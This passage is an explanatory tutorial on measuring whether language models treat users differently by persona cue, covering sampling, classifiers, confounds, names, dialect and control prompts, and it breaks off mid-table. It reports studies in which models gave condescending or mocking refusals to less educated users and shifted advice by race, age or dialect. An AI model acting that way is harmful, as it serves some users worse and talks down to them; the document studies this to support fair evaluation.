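# Testing whether language models respond differently to persona cues, and the pitfalls of measuring behaviour with classifiers

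## What is being tested, and what can produce a difference

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The prompt usually contains a question or task, and often other text, such as the user's job, a name, some earlier conversation, or an instruction to answer as a lawyer would. A persona cue is any text in the prompt that signals who the user is or what role the model should take.

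People test the effects of persona cues for different reasons. An auditor may suspect that an assistant gives worse medical advice to users who write in a non-standard dialect. A developer may want to know whether "You are an expert programmer" is worth including in a prompt. In both cases, the tester puts the same questions to the model under different cues, scores the replies, and checks whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain. Most of the difficulty is in interpreting a difference in scores.

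### User cues and assigned roles

A user cue is a persona cue about the person asking, as in "I am a nurse. How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" An assigned role is a persona cue about the model itself, as in "You are a doctor" followed by the same question. In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided the research literature the same way, into personalization, where the model adapts to the user's persona, and role-playing, where the model takes on a persona.

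An assigned role is an instruction, so a changed reply may be only compliance, and the interesting question tends to be how far the change extends. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 roles, including occupations and genders, and asked them about maths and history as well as values. One would expect the role of "a teacher" to affect the tone of a reply, but it is less obvious that it should affect the arithmetic.

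A user cue doesn't contain an instruction for the model. If a user asking about a carpet mentions being a nurse and the advice changes, someone has to decide whether it should have changed. User cues come in many forms, such as a stated job, a first name or a dialect, and these are not interchangeable. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) and *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) both found that the measured differences between groups depend on which cue signals the group.

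### A nurse, a plumber and 200 questions

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an assistant talks down to people in manual trades. She writes 200 everyday advice questions, called items, about stained carpets, parking fines, sore knees and leaking taps. She makes two versions of each item by placing a user cue before it, either "I am a nurse" or "I am a plumber", and changes nothing else. She then collects five replies to each version, which gives 200 × 5 = 1,000 replies under each cue, or 2,000 in all. The 1,000 replies under one cue make up an arm of the experiment, and replies to the same item under the two cues are matched responses.

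She scores one behaviour, whether the reply talks down to the user, as yes or no. A rubric in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) has a workable definition. One of its tone labels covers replies that help but assume low competence by oversimplifying or being needlessly didactic, such as "This is very easy, you just need to..."

Assistants have responded differently to users described as less educated. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short user biography, and read the refusals by hand. When Claude refused to answer less educated users, its language was condescending, patronizing or mocking 43.74 per cent of the time, compared with under 1 per cent for highly educated users. These are shares of refusals,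 so the shares of all replies were much smaller, and the models are long out of date. Still, the gap was far too wide to be explained by a few odd replies.

### Why one reply per cue shows nothing

A language model generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one by a weighted random draw. Each choice affects the probabilities at later steps, so an early difference can change the rest of the reply. The same prompt, entered twice, will therefore usually produce two different replies.

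A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but in practice replies often still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which in turn affects the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces further differences to the number and version of the graphics processors. Even where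 a temperature of zero makes replies repeatable, it gives the tester only one of the many replies that users at ordinary settings would see.

Suppose the assistant talks down in 10 per cent of its replies to any question, whichever cue the prompt contains, and the tester draws only one reply per question and cue. For about 18 of the 200 questions (0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent), the plumber's reply will talk down and the nurse's will not. A screenshot of any one of these pairs would look like convincing evidence of bias. About 18 other questions will show the reverse, but a tester looking for bias against plumbers may not look for those.

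*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that a single reply is one draw from a distribution, so two replies may differ by chance alone. The tester needs to compare the distributions, meaning all the replies the model could give to each prompt and their probabilities. These can't be written out in full, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so the tester has to sample from them. Five replies per question are too few to conclude much about any one question, but 1,000 per arm give a decent estimate of the average rate across all 200 questions.

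### From cue to test

In the experiment, the persona cue goes into the prompt, the model produces a response, a classifier scores the response, and a statistical test compares the scores in the two arms.

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, divided the early part of this chain into two steps. On their account, the model first infers the user's background from the text and then tailors its response to that background. Their example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, for whom the right answer is brown, while a British user who writes "colour" probably has a black and white ball in mind. The researchers could not set the inferred background directly, so they changed the text and compared the responses. Anyone who tests a model from outside has the same limitation. Such a test measures how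 the text affects the response, but doesn't show what the model inferred about the user.

A classifier is any automated procedure that labels or scores a response. It may be a rule (flag every reply that contains "it's really very simple"), a model trained on labelled examples, or an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to score responses against a written rubric. Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of replies with the behaviour that it flags, and specificity is the share of replies without the behaviour that it does not flag. If 100 of the 1,000 replies in an arm talk down to the user, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. The measured rate is therefore 12.5 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent, and more than a third of the flags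 are mistakes.

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations are compatible with a single underlying distribution. It starts from the null hypothesis, here that the choice of cue makes no difference. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one in the data. If p is 0.03 and the cue has no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance three times in a hundred. People often misread this as a 3 per cent chance that the cue has no effect, which the test does not measure. By convention many researchers, Jin and colleagues among them, call a result significant when p falls below 0.05. A larger p-value does not show that the two distributions are the same, since a test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

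*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) is a recent experiment with all these parts, though it compares models rather than persona cues. It gave sixty models the same scripted situations, including one in which the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and gets angrier with every turn. The study developed a codebook from a reading of transcripts, froze it, and had six language models apply it to every transcript. Three people also coded fifty of the transcripts so that the machine labels could be compared with theirs. Without a check of that kind, a reader cannot judge how much of a reported difference arose in the scoring.

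### Four sources of a measured difference

Suppose the classifier flags 12 per cent of the replies to the nurse and 16 per cent of the replies to the plumber. Four things can produce such a gap, alone or together: a change in the model's behaviour, other features of the prompt, classifier error and chance.

Changed behaviour is what the tester is after. The model really does talk down more often when the user claims to be a plumber.

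A confound is something that changes along with the persona and could produce the difference by itself. For example, "nurse" and "plumber" differ both in the sex that people associate with them and in the medical knowledge they imply, and either could change the model's response. Wording can also be a confound, because models react to small changes of phrasing that carry no information about a person. Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore compared their 162 roles with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" to measure how much variation rewording produces by itself. The roles produced more variation than the paraphrases in every model and on every dataset, so rewording alone is a poor explanation of their result.

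Other experiments are harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite essay prompts from standard American English into African-American English. The new prompts were longer, averaging 113 words instead of 96, and had nearly twice the punctuation. In one example, the instruction to support the answer with specific reasons became "Why you say that?" If the essays then differ in quality, the cause could be the dialect or the less detailed instruction. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conceded a similar problem with their generated biographies, which caricature the people they describe and may have exaggerated the results.

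In the example above, classifier error made a rate of 10 per cent appear as 12.5 per cent. If the model behaves identically under both cues, the same distortion in both arms does not create a difference between them, but a classifier that errs more often under one cue than the other can.

The remaining possible source of a difference is chance. With 1,000 replies per arm and no real difference, the two measured rates will still commonly differ by about a percentage point. A four-point difference would be unusual. A simple calculation gives it a p-value of about 0.01, though this treats all 2,000 replies as independent, and five replies to the same question are not quite independent. A small p-value is evidence only against chance. If a confound or a lopsided classifier produced the four points, the p-value will also be small, and collecting more replies will tend to make it smaller.

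### When a difference is a fault

Even after the tester has ruled out confounds, classifier error and chance, a model that responds differently to two users may be right to do so. Jin and colleagues chose their three case studies to show this. They consider it desirable for a model to adapt to American or British usage, and harmful for it to write worse essays for people who use a non-standard variety of English. The remaining case is mixed. When the prompt stated that the user held some false belief, GPT-4's accuracy on the question that followed fell by about 7 percentage points, from a baseline of 89 per cent. Jin and colleagues think such answers may please the user in the moment but damage society.

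*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) found that models used more scholarly vocabulary with faculty and graduate students than with some other library users, and interpreted this as a sensible match of terms to expertise. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that markers of race, gender and age in a user's writing shift the answers on medicine, law, government benefits and salaries. These shifts are much harder to defend than the difference in vocabulary, though a patient's age can be medically relevant.

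OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, rules out some differences between responses and approves of others. It says that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not vary with how the user phrases it. However, it approves of using a user's stored history to interpret an ambiguous question. "Who's on the roster of the giants?" could refer to several teams, but if the history shows that the user is a San Francisco Giants fan, the assistant can list that team's players straight away.

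Talking down to plumbers is close to simplification, which is sometimes what a user needs. On the leaking tap question, explaining what a stopcock is would help most nurses but would be condescending to a plumber, so an assistant that gave both users the same text would treat one of them worse. On the carpet question, it is hard to think of any reason for the job to matter. The test can't distinguish these cases, so the tester has to, preferably by going through the 200 questions before any replies come in and marking those where the job bears on the answer. Rauba and colleagues require much the same of anyone who uses their method to judge a model's reliability. In their heart-disease example, changing the patient's name should not affect the recommendation, but a change in cholesterol that moves the patient into a different risk level should.

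## Choosing the persona cue

The tester with the 200 advice questions wrote "I am a plumber" because it was the easiest way to put a trade in the prompt. She could instead have put the job in a user profile, or opened with an earlier exchange about soldering a pipe. If the assistant talks down to the user with one of these cues but not another, her conclusion about plumbers depends on which cue she chose.

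A researcher who wants to claim that the assistant condescends to plumbers has to argue that the sentence she used as a cue conveyed the user's job and nothing else that could affect the reply. She doesn't need this argument if she claims only that the sentence makes the advice more condescending.

### Information equivalence

Researchers who run survey experiments have the same problem. They give people slightly different versions of a written scenario and compare the answers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out what such a comparison requires. Two versions are information equivalent if they lead a reader to the same beliefs about every background feature of the scenario, so that only beliefs about the attribute of interest differ. If Z is the version (0 or 1) and Bᵢ stands for the background beliefs of reader i, the condition is

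Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every i.

In Dafoe and colleagues' main example, researchers ask people whether they would support an attack on a country that is developing nuclear weapons. Some people read that the country is "a democracy" and others that it is "not a democracy". Since real democracies are more often in Europe, the first group also becomes more likely to picture a European country. If that group is less willing to attack, the reason may be that the country is a democracy or that they imagine it is in Europe. Assigning the versions at random doesn't help, because the wording changes both beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues found any awareness of this problem in only 14 per cent of the scenario experiments they reviewed. The problem is much smaller when a study is about the wording itself, such as whether people support a programme less when it is called "welfare" rather than "assistance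 to the poor".

When readers infer more than a cue states, they are expected to follow real-world correlations, so a researcher can often predict these extra inferences. For example, readers may assume that a nurse is a woman and a plumber is a man. Dafoe and colleagues, who make this argument, tested people, but it should also apply to prompts because a language model trained on human writing has absorbed many of the same correlations.

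They also tried three remedies. Asking readers to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work. Specifying background details worked for those details and for others closely tied to them. For the plumber, this would mean writing "I am a 40-year-old man and I work as a plumber" and changing only the job in the other arm, which fixes age and sex but leaves income and schooling open. Describing a chance event that gave the country (or person) the attribute tended to reduce the imbalance in all background beliefs. This third remedy has complications of its own, though, and a story about how someone became a plumber by chance would be out of place in a question about carpets.

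### Names

Names are the cue with the longest record. In a correspondence audit, researchers send out nearly identical job applications under different names and count the replies. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), found that applications with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks. The design suits language models well because changing a name leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and in real use an assistant may have the user's name from their account.

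Names are a problematic cue because they also suggest social class. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected 151,899 judgements of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people in the United States. Respondents thought people with typically Black names had less education and lower incomes than those with White or Asian names, and they ranked people with Hispanic names lower still on both. In one of the five studies, the researchers also stated the person's degree. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than those with White names, although the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

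Bertrand and Mullainathan used demographic data to argue that the names in their study probably signalled race alone. Crabtree and colleagues reply that the signal depends on how people perceive a name, and that Americans often misjudge economic facts. Other researchers accept that the names may also signal class but doubt that this affects how subjects behave. It may still affect a language model, so a tester who finds that "Lakisha" gets a lower salary recommendation than "Emily" can't tell from this alone whether race or class is responsible.

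In the income ratings, Richard, Mary, Roosevelt, Lakisha and Guadalupe each differed significantly from their group's average. *Black Names Aren't That Simple*, a summary in Contexts magazine of work by the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, reports that he attributes much of the disagreement between audits to loose selection of "Black" names. He used New York birth records, which list the mother's education along with the name and race. Testers can use such records to choose names that differ in race but are similar in class.

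A name can suggest age as well as race and gender. Franziska Weeber and colleagues took the names in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* from North Carolina's voter register. The register gave them the average age of people with each name, so they could vary race while holding age and gender constant. They had no good name for a non-binary user, so they used unisex names and called the persona "unisex", because many men and women have such names.

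### Stated identities and profile entries

The tester can also state the attribute directly. This gives her the most control, since the two prompts can differ by a single word and the model is unlikely to miss the cue. However, the prompts can be unrealistic. People mention their jobs when they ask for advice, but few state their race before asking about overtime pay. Someone who does may seem to want an answer that takes it into account. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a stated attribute as this kind of request, even when it has no bearing on the question.

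A profile or memory entry avoids some of that awkwardness. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to later prompts, so an entry such as "User is a plumber" can appear even if the user hasn't mentioned their job in that conversation. The entry can also include a name. The cue is realistic for a product with such a feature if the tester copies the product's format.

Stating an attribute explicitly does not make the prompts information equivalent, because readers still infer other attributes from it. For example, a reader told that a country is "a democracy" still makes guesses about which continent it is on.

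### Dialect

Dialect is the only user cue that changes the wording of the question itself. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Manuel Tonneau and colleagues used a small model to translate advice questions from standard American English into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". A careful tester can still hold much of the question fixed. In this study, the translations preserved every number and the typical length did not change. A native speaker checked all 546 translated components and corrected two.

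Even so, a dialect signals more than race. It also varies with region and formality, and the AAVE questions scored about two-thirds of a school grade lower on a standard readability formula, though that formula was built for standard English. Not all AAVE speakers are Black, and many Black Americans don't speak it. AAVE also has no obvious White counterpart. Any distinctively White dialect would also signal a region or class, so Tonneau and colleagues compared AAVE with unmarked standard English.

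Dialect is still worth testing because many people write in AAVE, and an assistant that serves them worse is flawed whatever the cause. The result supports a claim about users who write in AAVE, but extending that claim to Black users requires further evidence.

### Earlier conversations

Earlier turns in a chat are included in the model's prompt and may reveal something about the user. Weeber and colleagues therefore consider real conversation histories the most realistic of their cues, but such histories are also the hardest to control. Tonneau and colleagues used histories from people who had reported their race and gender. Adding these histories raised the average prompt length from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the dataset, and made the text far more positive in tone, partly because the histories included the assistant's cheerful replies.

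The topic of conversation is another confound. The researchers could match conversations by their opening message in only one of the two datasets. A sample conversation from the other begins with the opinion that African Americans should receive reparations. If the model's legal advice changes after such a conversation, the cause could be that opinion or just that politics came up.

Testers sometimes have a language model write the histories, which is cheaper and lets them choose the topic, but the model may produce caricatures. Weeber and colleagues cite work showing that models overuse racial markers and culturally coded language when they write personas.

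### Whether the model notices the cue

Tonneau and colleagues gave the cued prompts back to the models and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows the percentage of Black-cued prompts that each model classified as "Black", and the average prompt length. The same questions without a cue averaged 42 words.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 | Words in prompt |
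|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 | 49 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 42 |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6–35.6 | 48 |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 182–288 |

These figures matter most when a test finds no difference. If an assistant gives Tyrone and Greg the same advice, race may not affect its advice, or the assistant may not have connected the names with race. Stating the race rules out the second explanation for most models, but it makes the prompt odd.

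Asking the model is only a rough check, however, because its answer may not reflect what influenced its advice. OLMo 2 never classified an AAVE writer as Black, yet it recommended salaries 8 per cent lower for the AAVE questions than for the standard ones. Either the model reacted to the language without inferring race, or it made an inference that the classification question did not reveal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, although Tonneau and colleagues favour the first.

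### Six cues and ten personas

Weeber and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of cues, testing six. Four put a name or a stated attribute in either the user's message or the system prompt, which is text the operator places ahead of the conversation. The other two were kinds of conversation history, one from real people and one generated by a model. The ten personas covered three genders, four racial or ethnic groups and three age bands. Seven models, mostly small and none current, answered 1,666 questions. With five instances of each cue and three replies to each prompt, this came to about 10.5 million responses.

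The questions fell into eight tasks. Five, with 100 questions each, covered health, law, salaries, benefits and politics. In the other three, the model had to judge whether a medical claim was true, judge whether a Reddit poster had behaved badly, or write about a political issue. Crossing the eight tasks with gender, race and age gave 24 comparisons for each cue.

Stating an attribute in the user's message produced a significant difference between personas in 20 of the 24 pairwise comparisons. Moving the same statement to the system prompt reduced this to ten. Real conversation histories produced a difference in nine comparisons, and a name in the system prompt in one. Weeber and colleagues think the user's message has more influence because it comes later, but they also mention an earlier study that found more bias from system prompts, so there is no general rule yet.

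The size of some differences depended on the cue. When the user's message stated an age, the models recommended salaries about $7,800 higher for people of 55 and over than for those under 35. With names typical of the two age groups, the difference was less than $100. Models also more often told Black personas than White ones to seek medical care. The gap was 8.9 percentage points with a stated race, 1.3 points with real histories and almost zero with names.

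The direction of the difference also changed with the cue. When the prompt stated the persona's race, the models agreed with the forum's verdict on the Reddit posts 4 points more often for White personas than for Black ones. With real conversation histories, they agreed 1.2 points less often for White personas. Both differences were statistically significant, so a study that used only one cue could have reported either result.

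The findings for real histories need some caution. Each persona had only five conversations, and nobody controlled their topics. The statistical tests counted each of the thousands of replies as a separate observation, which made the results look more certain than five conversations per persona could justify. If one of the five was an argument about abortion, it would strongly affect the average. Single-cue studies often have the same weakness, so this is not a reason to trust them more.

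### The kind of cue and the group it signals

Tonneau and colleagues used fewer models but many more instances. They expanded 501 questions to 14,440, all on matters where race and gender should make no difference. Combining these with names, stated identities, AAVE and conversation histories produced 14.8 million prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered with a yes, a no or a salary figure.

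For each question, the researchers calculated how far a cue shifted the answer from the one the model gave with no cue. They then correlated the shifts from different cues. A correlation of 1 means two cues raised and lowered the answers to the same questions in the same proportions, and 0 means their effects were unrelated. Different lists of names for the same group correlated at about 0.99, and histories from different datasets at 0.92. Names and stated identities correlated at 0.84. Histories correlated with the other kinds of cue at about 0.7, and dialect did so at only 0.49.

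A further comparison gives stronger evidence against the idea that these cues measure race. The shifts correlated at 0.98 when the researchers switched from Black to White and kept the kind of cue fixed, but at only 0.66 when they switched the kind of cue and kept the race fixed. The kind of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it was supposed to signal.

The effects of different name lists for the same group correlated at 0.99, though the lists had few names in common. One set of White men's names includes Bill, Gary and Walter, which suggest older men, and another has Avrohom and Yitzchok, which suggest religion at least as strongly as race. Black and White names also correlated at 0.99 with each other, so much of the shared shift probably comes from adding any name at all in the same bracketed memory line, rather than from a consistent response to Whiteness. Testing a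 placebo cue in the same format would show how much.

The direction of the Black–White gap depended on the cue. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome under a Black cue by the average under the matching White cue, so a ratio of 1 means parity. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, the ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024 across cues. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with 95 per cent confidence intervals that did not overlap.

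These gaps are small, with no ratio more than about 8 per cent from parity, and small gaps change sign easily, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen to a large gap. However, the intervals make chance an unlikely explanation for the reversals. The lack of a White dialect cannot explain all of them either, because the comparison of men and women involved no dialect and also had reversals in eight of nine combinations. For race, a test with one cue would have disagreed with the majority result across cues 32.4 per cent of the time.

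### Why the two correlations disagree

Weeber and colleagues describe their cues as very strongly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96, while Tonneau and colleagues call the agreement partial. The two groups correlated different quantities, so both descriptions can be true of the same data.

Suppose a model answers five medical questions, and the figures below are the percentages of replies that tell the user to see a doctor.

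| Question | No cue | Cue A | Cue B | Shift under A | Shift under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 10 | +4 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 34 | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | 50 | 54 | 50 | +4 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 74 | 0 | +4 |
| 5 | 90 | 94 | 90 | +4 | 0 |

Weeber and colleagues correlated outcome levels, like those in the columns for cue A and cue B. They used a rank correlation, which is exactly 1 for these columns because both cues put the five questions in the same order. With either cue, the answer is yes for chest pain and no for a paper cut. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer without a cue, which removes the differences between questions. The correlation of the shifts in the table is −1 because each cue affects exactly the questions that the other does not.

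The shifts are more relevant to a test of personas, but random error can distort their correlations. Both shifts for a question subtract the same no-cue answer, which with GPT-5.2 was a single reply. Any random error in that reply enters both shifts and pushes the correlation up. Dialect shifts also contain more random variation than name shifts, because each question had only one AAVE version, while the average for Black names covered 100 names per list. This extra variation would lower their correlation with anything else, so part of the gap between 0.99 and 0.49 may be noise. Neither kind of correlation can replace calculating the difference between the groups under each cue and checking whether it persists across cues.

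### Assigned roles

An assigned role is usually the least ambiguous cue, because it is an instruction. It is also realistic if the claim concerns prompts that developers write. But the same role can be assigned in many ways. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) sampled 47 earlier papers for *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* and found three common ones: directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and through a short scripted interview in which the persona has already stated her race and gender. The papers also differed in whether they conveyed the group through a plain description, labelled categories, or a surname with a title, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

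Combining these gave nine types of prompt, each in two phrasings. Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups, and answered survey questions as members of eight. To measure stereotyping, Lutz and colleagues counted the words that occurred significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas. "Resilience" was one such word for Black personas, and "heritage" was one for several other groups.

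Names and the interview format produced the fewest such words in every model. Wording sometimes had a very large effect. A language detector classed 98.8 per cent of OLMo 2 32B's self-descriptions as not English when the model was asked in the third person to think of someone described as Hispanic, although the whole prompt was in English. The figure was zero in the interview format. An experimenter who used only one of these templates would have reported either an extreme stereotype or none.

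Lutz and colleagues conclude that names and interviews represent groups better, but names may only appear to do so because the model doesn't always recognise the group. Some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe French people, including a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris. On survey questions that tested how well models matched the opinions of real groups, names did not improve the best-performing model's results, while the interview format with a stated identity did. A drop in stereotyped language could come from a fairer portrayal or from a failed cue, so a tester should check which group the model is portraying.

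### How many cues, and how many instances of each

There is no standard number of cues or wordings to test, but the minimum depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether one line in her own system prompt improves the answers needs to test only that line. To claim that the role itself helps, she needs to test several wordings of it, in more than one format.

Testing a claim about a kind of cue, such as distinctively Black names, requires many examples of it. Suppose the true rate of condescending replies varies from name to name within a group, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The average over k randomly chosen names then has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 4/√k points, and collecting more replies per name does not reduce it. The standard error of the difference between two groups is √2 times as large. With five names per group it is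 about 2.5 points, so a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance. With 50 names it is 0.8 points. Weeber and colleagues used five names per persona, Lutz and colleagues ten, and Tonneau and colleagues 50 from each list for every combination of race and gender. Adding names is easy, so there is little reason to use only five. Real conversations are harder to get, but a tester who uses them as cues needs at least as many because they vary more.

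Adding more names won't average out a class difference that runs through the whole group. To support a claim about people, the tester therefore needs more than one kind of cue, including at least one that people in the group actually produce. Ideally the cues should also differ in what else they suggest, because two cues that both suggest a low income can agree for that reason alone. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue, with the range, instead of a pooled figure. If the direction of the effect changes from cue to cue, the general claim about the group is wrong, though a narrower claim such as "the assistant gives worse advice to people who write in AAVE" may still be true.

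The tester with the 200 questions wanted to know about manual trades, and one plumber cannot represent them all. She could use 20 trades and compare them with 20 other jobs that have a similar balance of men and women, then repeat the test with the job in a profile entry. Testing either kind of cue need not take more replies than she had planned, because five different tradespeople can each ask a question once instead of the same plumber asking it five times.

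## Building control prompts and collecting matched responses

If a model talks down in 12 per cent of its replies to nurses and 16 per cent of its replies to plumbers, it may condescend to plumbers in particular, or it may talk down to everyone else 16 per cent of the time and less often to nurses. These problems have different remedies, but comparing only the two personas can't distinguish them. The tester also needs control prompts that ask the same questions and either keep some features of the persona prompt without the persona or present the same persona in another form.

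### No cue and a placebo cue

The simplest control is the question by itself, which gives the rate for a user who has disclosed nothing. Some published tests omit this control. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve a model's performance, and criticised three for not testing the model without a persona.

Adding a persona cue to a bare question adds both a persona and an extra sentence. To control for the extra sentence, a placebo cue uses one of similar form and length, in the same position, that says nothing relevant about the persona. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) shows how results can mislead without such a control, though its experiment did not involve personas. It tested a small model trained on French. Placing French–English vocabulary entries before English test questions seemed to raise scores on three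 tests by 5 to 9 percentage points, as if the model had used the translations. In a rerun, relevant entries raised scores by 2.33 points and random, unrelated entries raised them by 2.60. The rest of the original gain came from the answer template, which had been in French for prompts with entries and in English for those without.

A placebo can also support the original reading. In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) gave simulated trading agents a mandate, such as preserving capital, and repeated it at every step. For the placebo, they replaced the reminder with regulatory boilerplate of the same length. The placebo agents would behave like the reminded ones if any text in that position had the effect, or like agents with no reminder if only the content mattered. The researchers concluded that the content mattered.

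A placebo prompt can itself change a model's choices. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) had models make 110 choices, for example between a rounded figure for a headline and the exact one, and measured how closely two sets of choices agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's agreement with a second run of itself was 0.979, and this fell to 0.918 when the system prompt contained the model's own description of itself. Unrelated prose of about the same length moved the choices only modestly less, so the drop can't all be attributed to what the description said. The unrelated prose came in two styles, one about everyday scenes and one about physical processes, in case the mood of a single passage affected the choices. Testers should use several placebos for the same reason.

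The placebo should not be another persona. *PsyAgent* (2026) compared a personality profile with a control prompt of nearly identical length (both averaged 514 tokens), but the control used content from a mismatched profile. That content may have contradicted other cues in the prompt, as the paper acknowledges, so the control was not neutral. "I am a lawyer" would be a poor placebo for the test of jobs. "I am a twin" is better because it has the same form as "I am a plumber" and no bearing on carpets or parking fines.

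### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also measured how much irrelevant details affect a model's answers. They gave nine open models 21,575 questions across 27 tasks, on subjects such as law, physics and algebra, with answers that a program could check. Some prompts began with one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") and others with one of six colours ("Your favorite color is green"). For each model and task, the researchers compared the worst score under any name, or any colour, with the score without a persona.

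The difference was significant in 14 to 59 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Bigger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

Taking the worst of twelve scores exaggerates how often names matter. If names had no effect, each would still have a 2.5 per cent chance of scoring significantly below the baseline in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. With twelve independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975¹², or 26 per cent. With six colours it is 14 per cent. The comparisons share a baseline, so they aren't independent. Even so, chance could account for much of the lower end of the range, but not for 59 per cent. A regression that averaged over the names and colours also found a significant drop.

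Control prompts provide a baseline for persona effects. If "You are an expert in physics" raises a score by 2 points and "Your favorite color is green" raises it by the same amount, the expertise probably didn't cause the increase.

### Paraphrases and second instances

A paraphrase arm keeps the persona and changes the wording. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tested three wordings of one assigned role: "You are a native {Language} speaker", and two versions that added "who grew up using that language" or "who currently uses that language". The study compared the resulting advice with advice that models generated in the language itself. With all three wordings, the persona advice contained less language about power and more tentative language. Some other differences, such as those in achievement language and conflict, were significant with only some of the wordings.

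A tester who paraphrases one persona cue has to paraphrase the other in the same way. If she changes "I am a plumber" to "I work as a plumber", she also has to change "I am a nurse" to "I work as a nurse", because she is measuring the difference between the model's responses to the two. She can then check whether that difference persists, and use a formal test to compare it with the variation that harmless rewording produces.

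A second instance is a different example of the same kind of persona, such as another name typical of the same group or another trade. The tester's design already has 20 trades, so she can divide them at random into two groups of ten, compare the groups, and repeat this many times. If random halves of the trades often differ by 4 points, a 4-point gap between trades and other jobs could come from the same ordinary variation. She can also collect one arm twice with identical prompts, as Babu and colleagues did to get their figure of 0.979, so that any difference between the two runs is noise.

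### Moving the cue between system and user prompt

In a real product, the user's job may come from a stored profile in the system prompt, so a result for "I am a plumber" in the user's message may not apply. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the position of the identity matters, by having six commercial models, now superseded, describe 50 demographic groups to users from each of those groups. In every model except GPT-4o mini, the negative tone of the descriptions varied more with the user's identity when that identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. For example, a description of centrists for a socialist user was neutral when the identity was in the user's message, but said that centrists serve to maintain inequality when it was in the system prompt.

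The two positions had different wording, though. The user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt named the identity and also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could produce a partisan description of centrists in either position. The system version also replaced "You are a helpful assistant", the system prompt used in the other arm. When Weeber and colleagues moved the same statement between positions, it produced significant differences more often in the user's message. To isolate the effect of position, a tester has to keep the wording as similar as grammar allows and the rest of the system prompt unchanged.

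### The arms for the 200 questions

The tester now has eight arms of 1,000 replies each, or 8,000 in all.

| Arm | Text added to the question | What the arm helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | "I am a plumber." | (main comparison) |
| Other jobs | "I am a nurse." | (main comparison) |
| No cue | nothing | that the other jobs moved and the trades did not |
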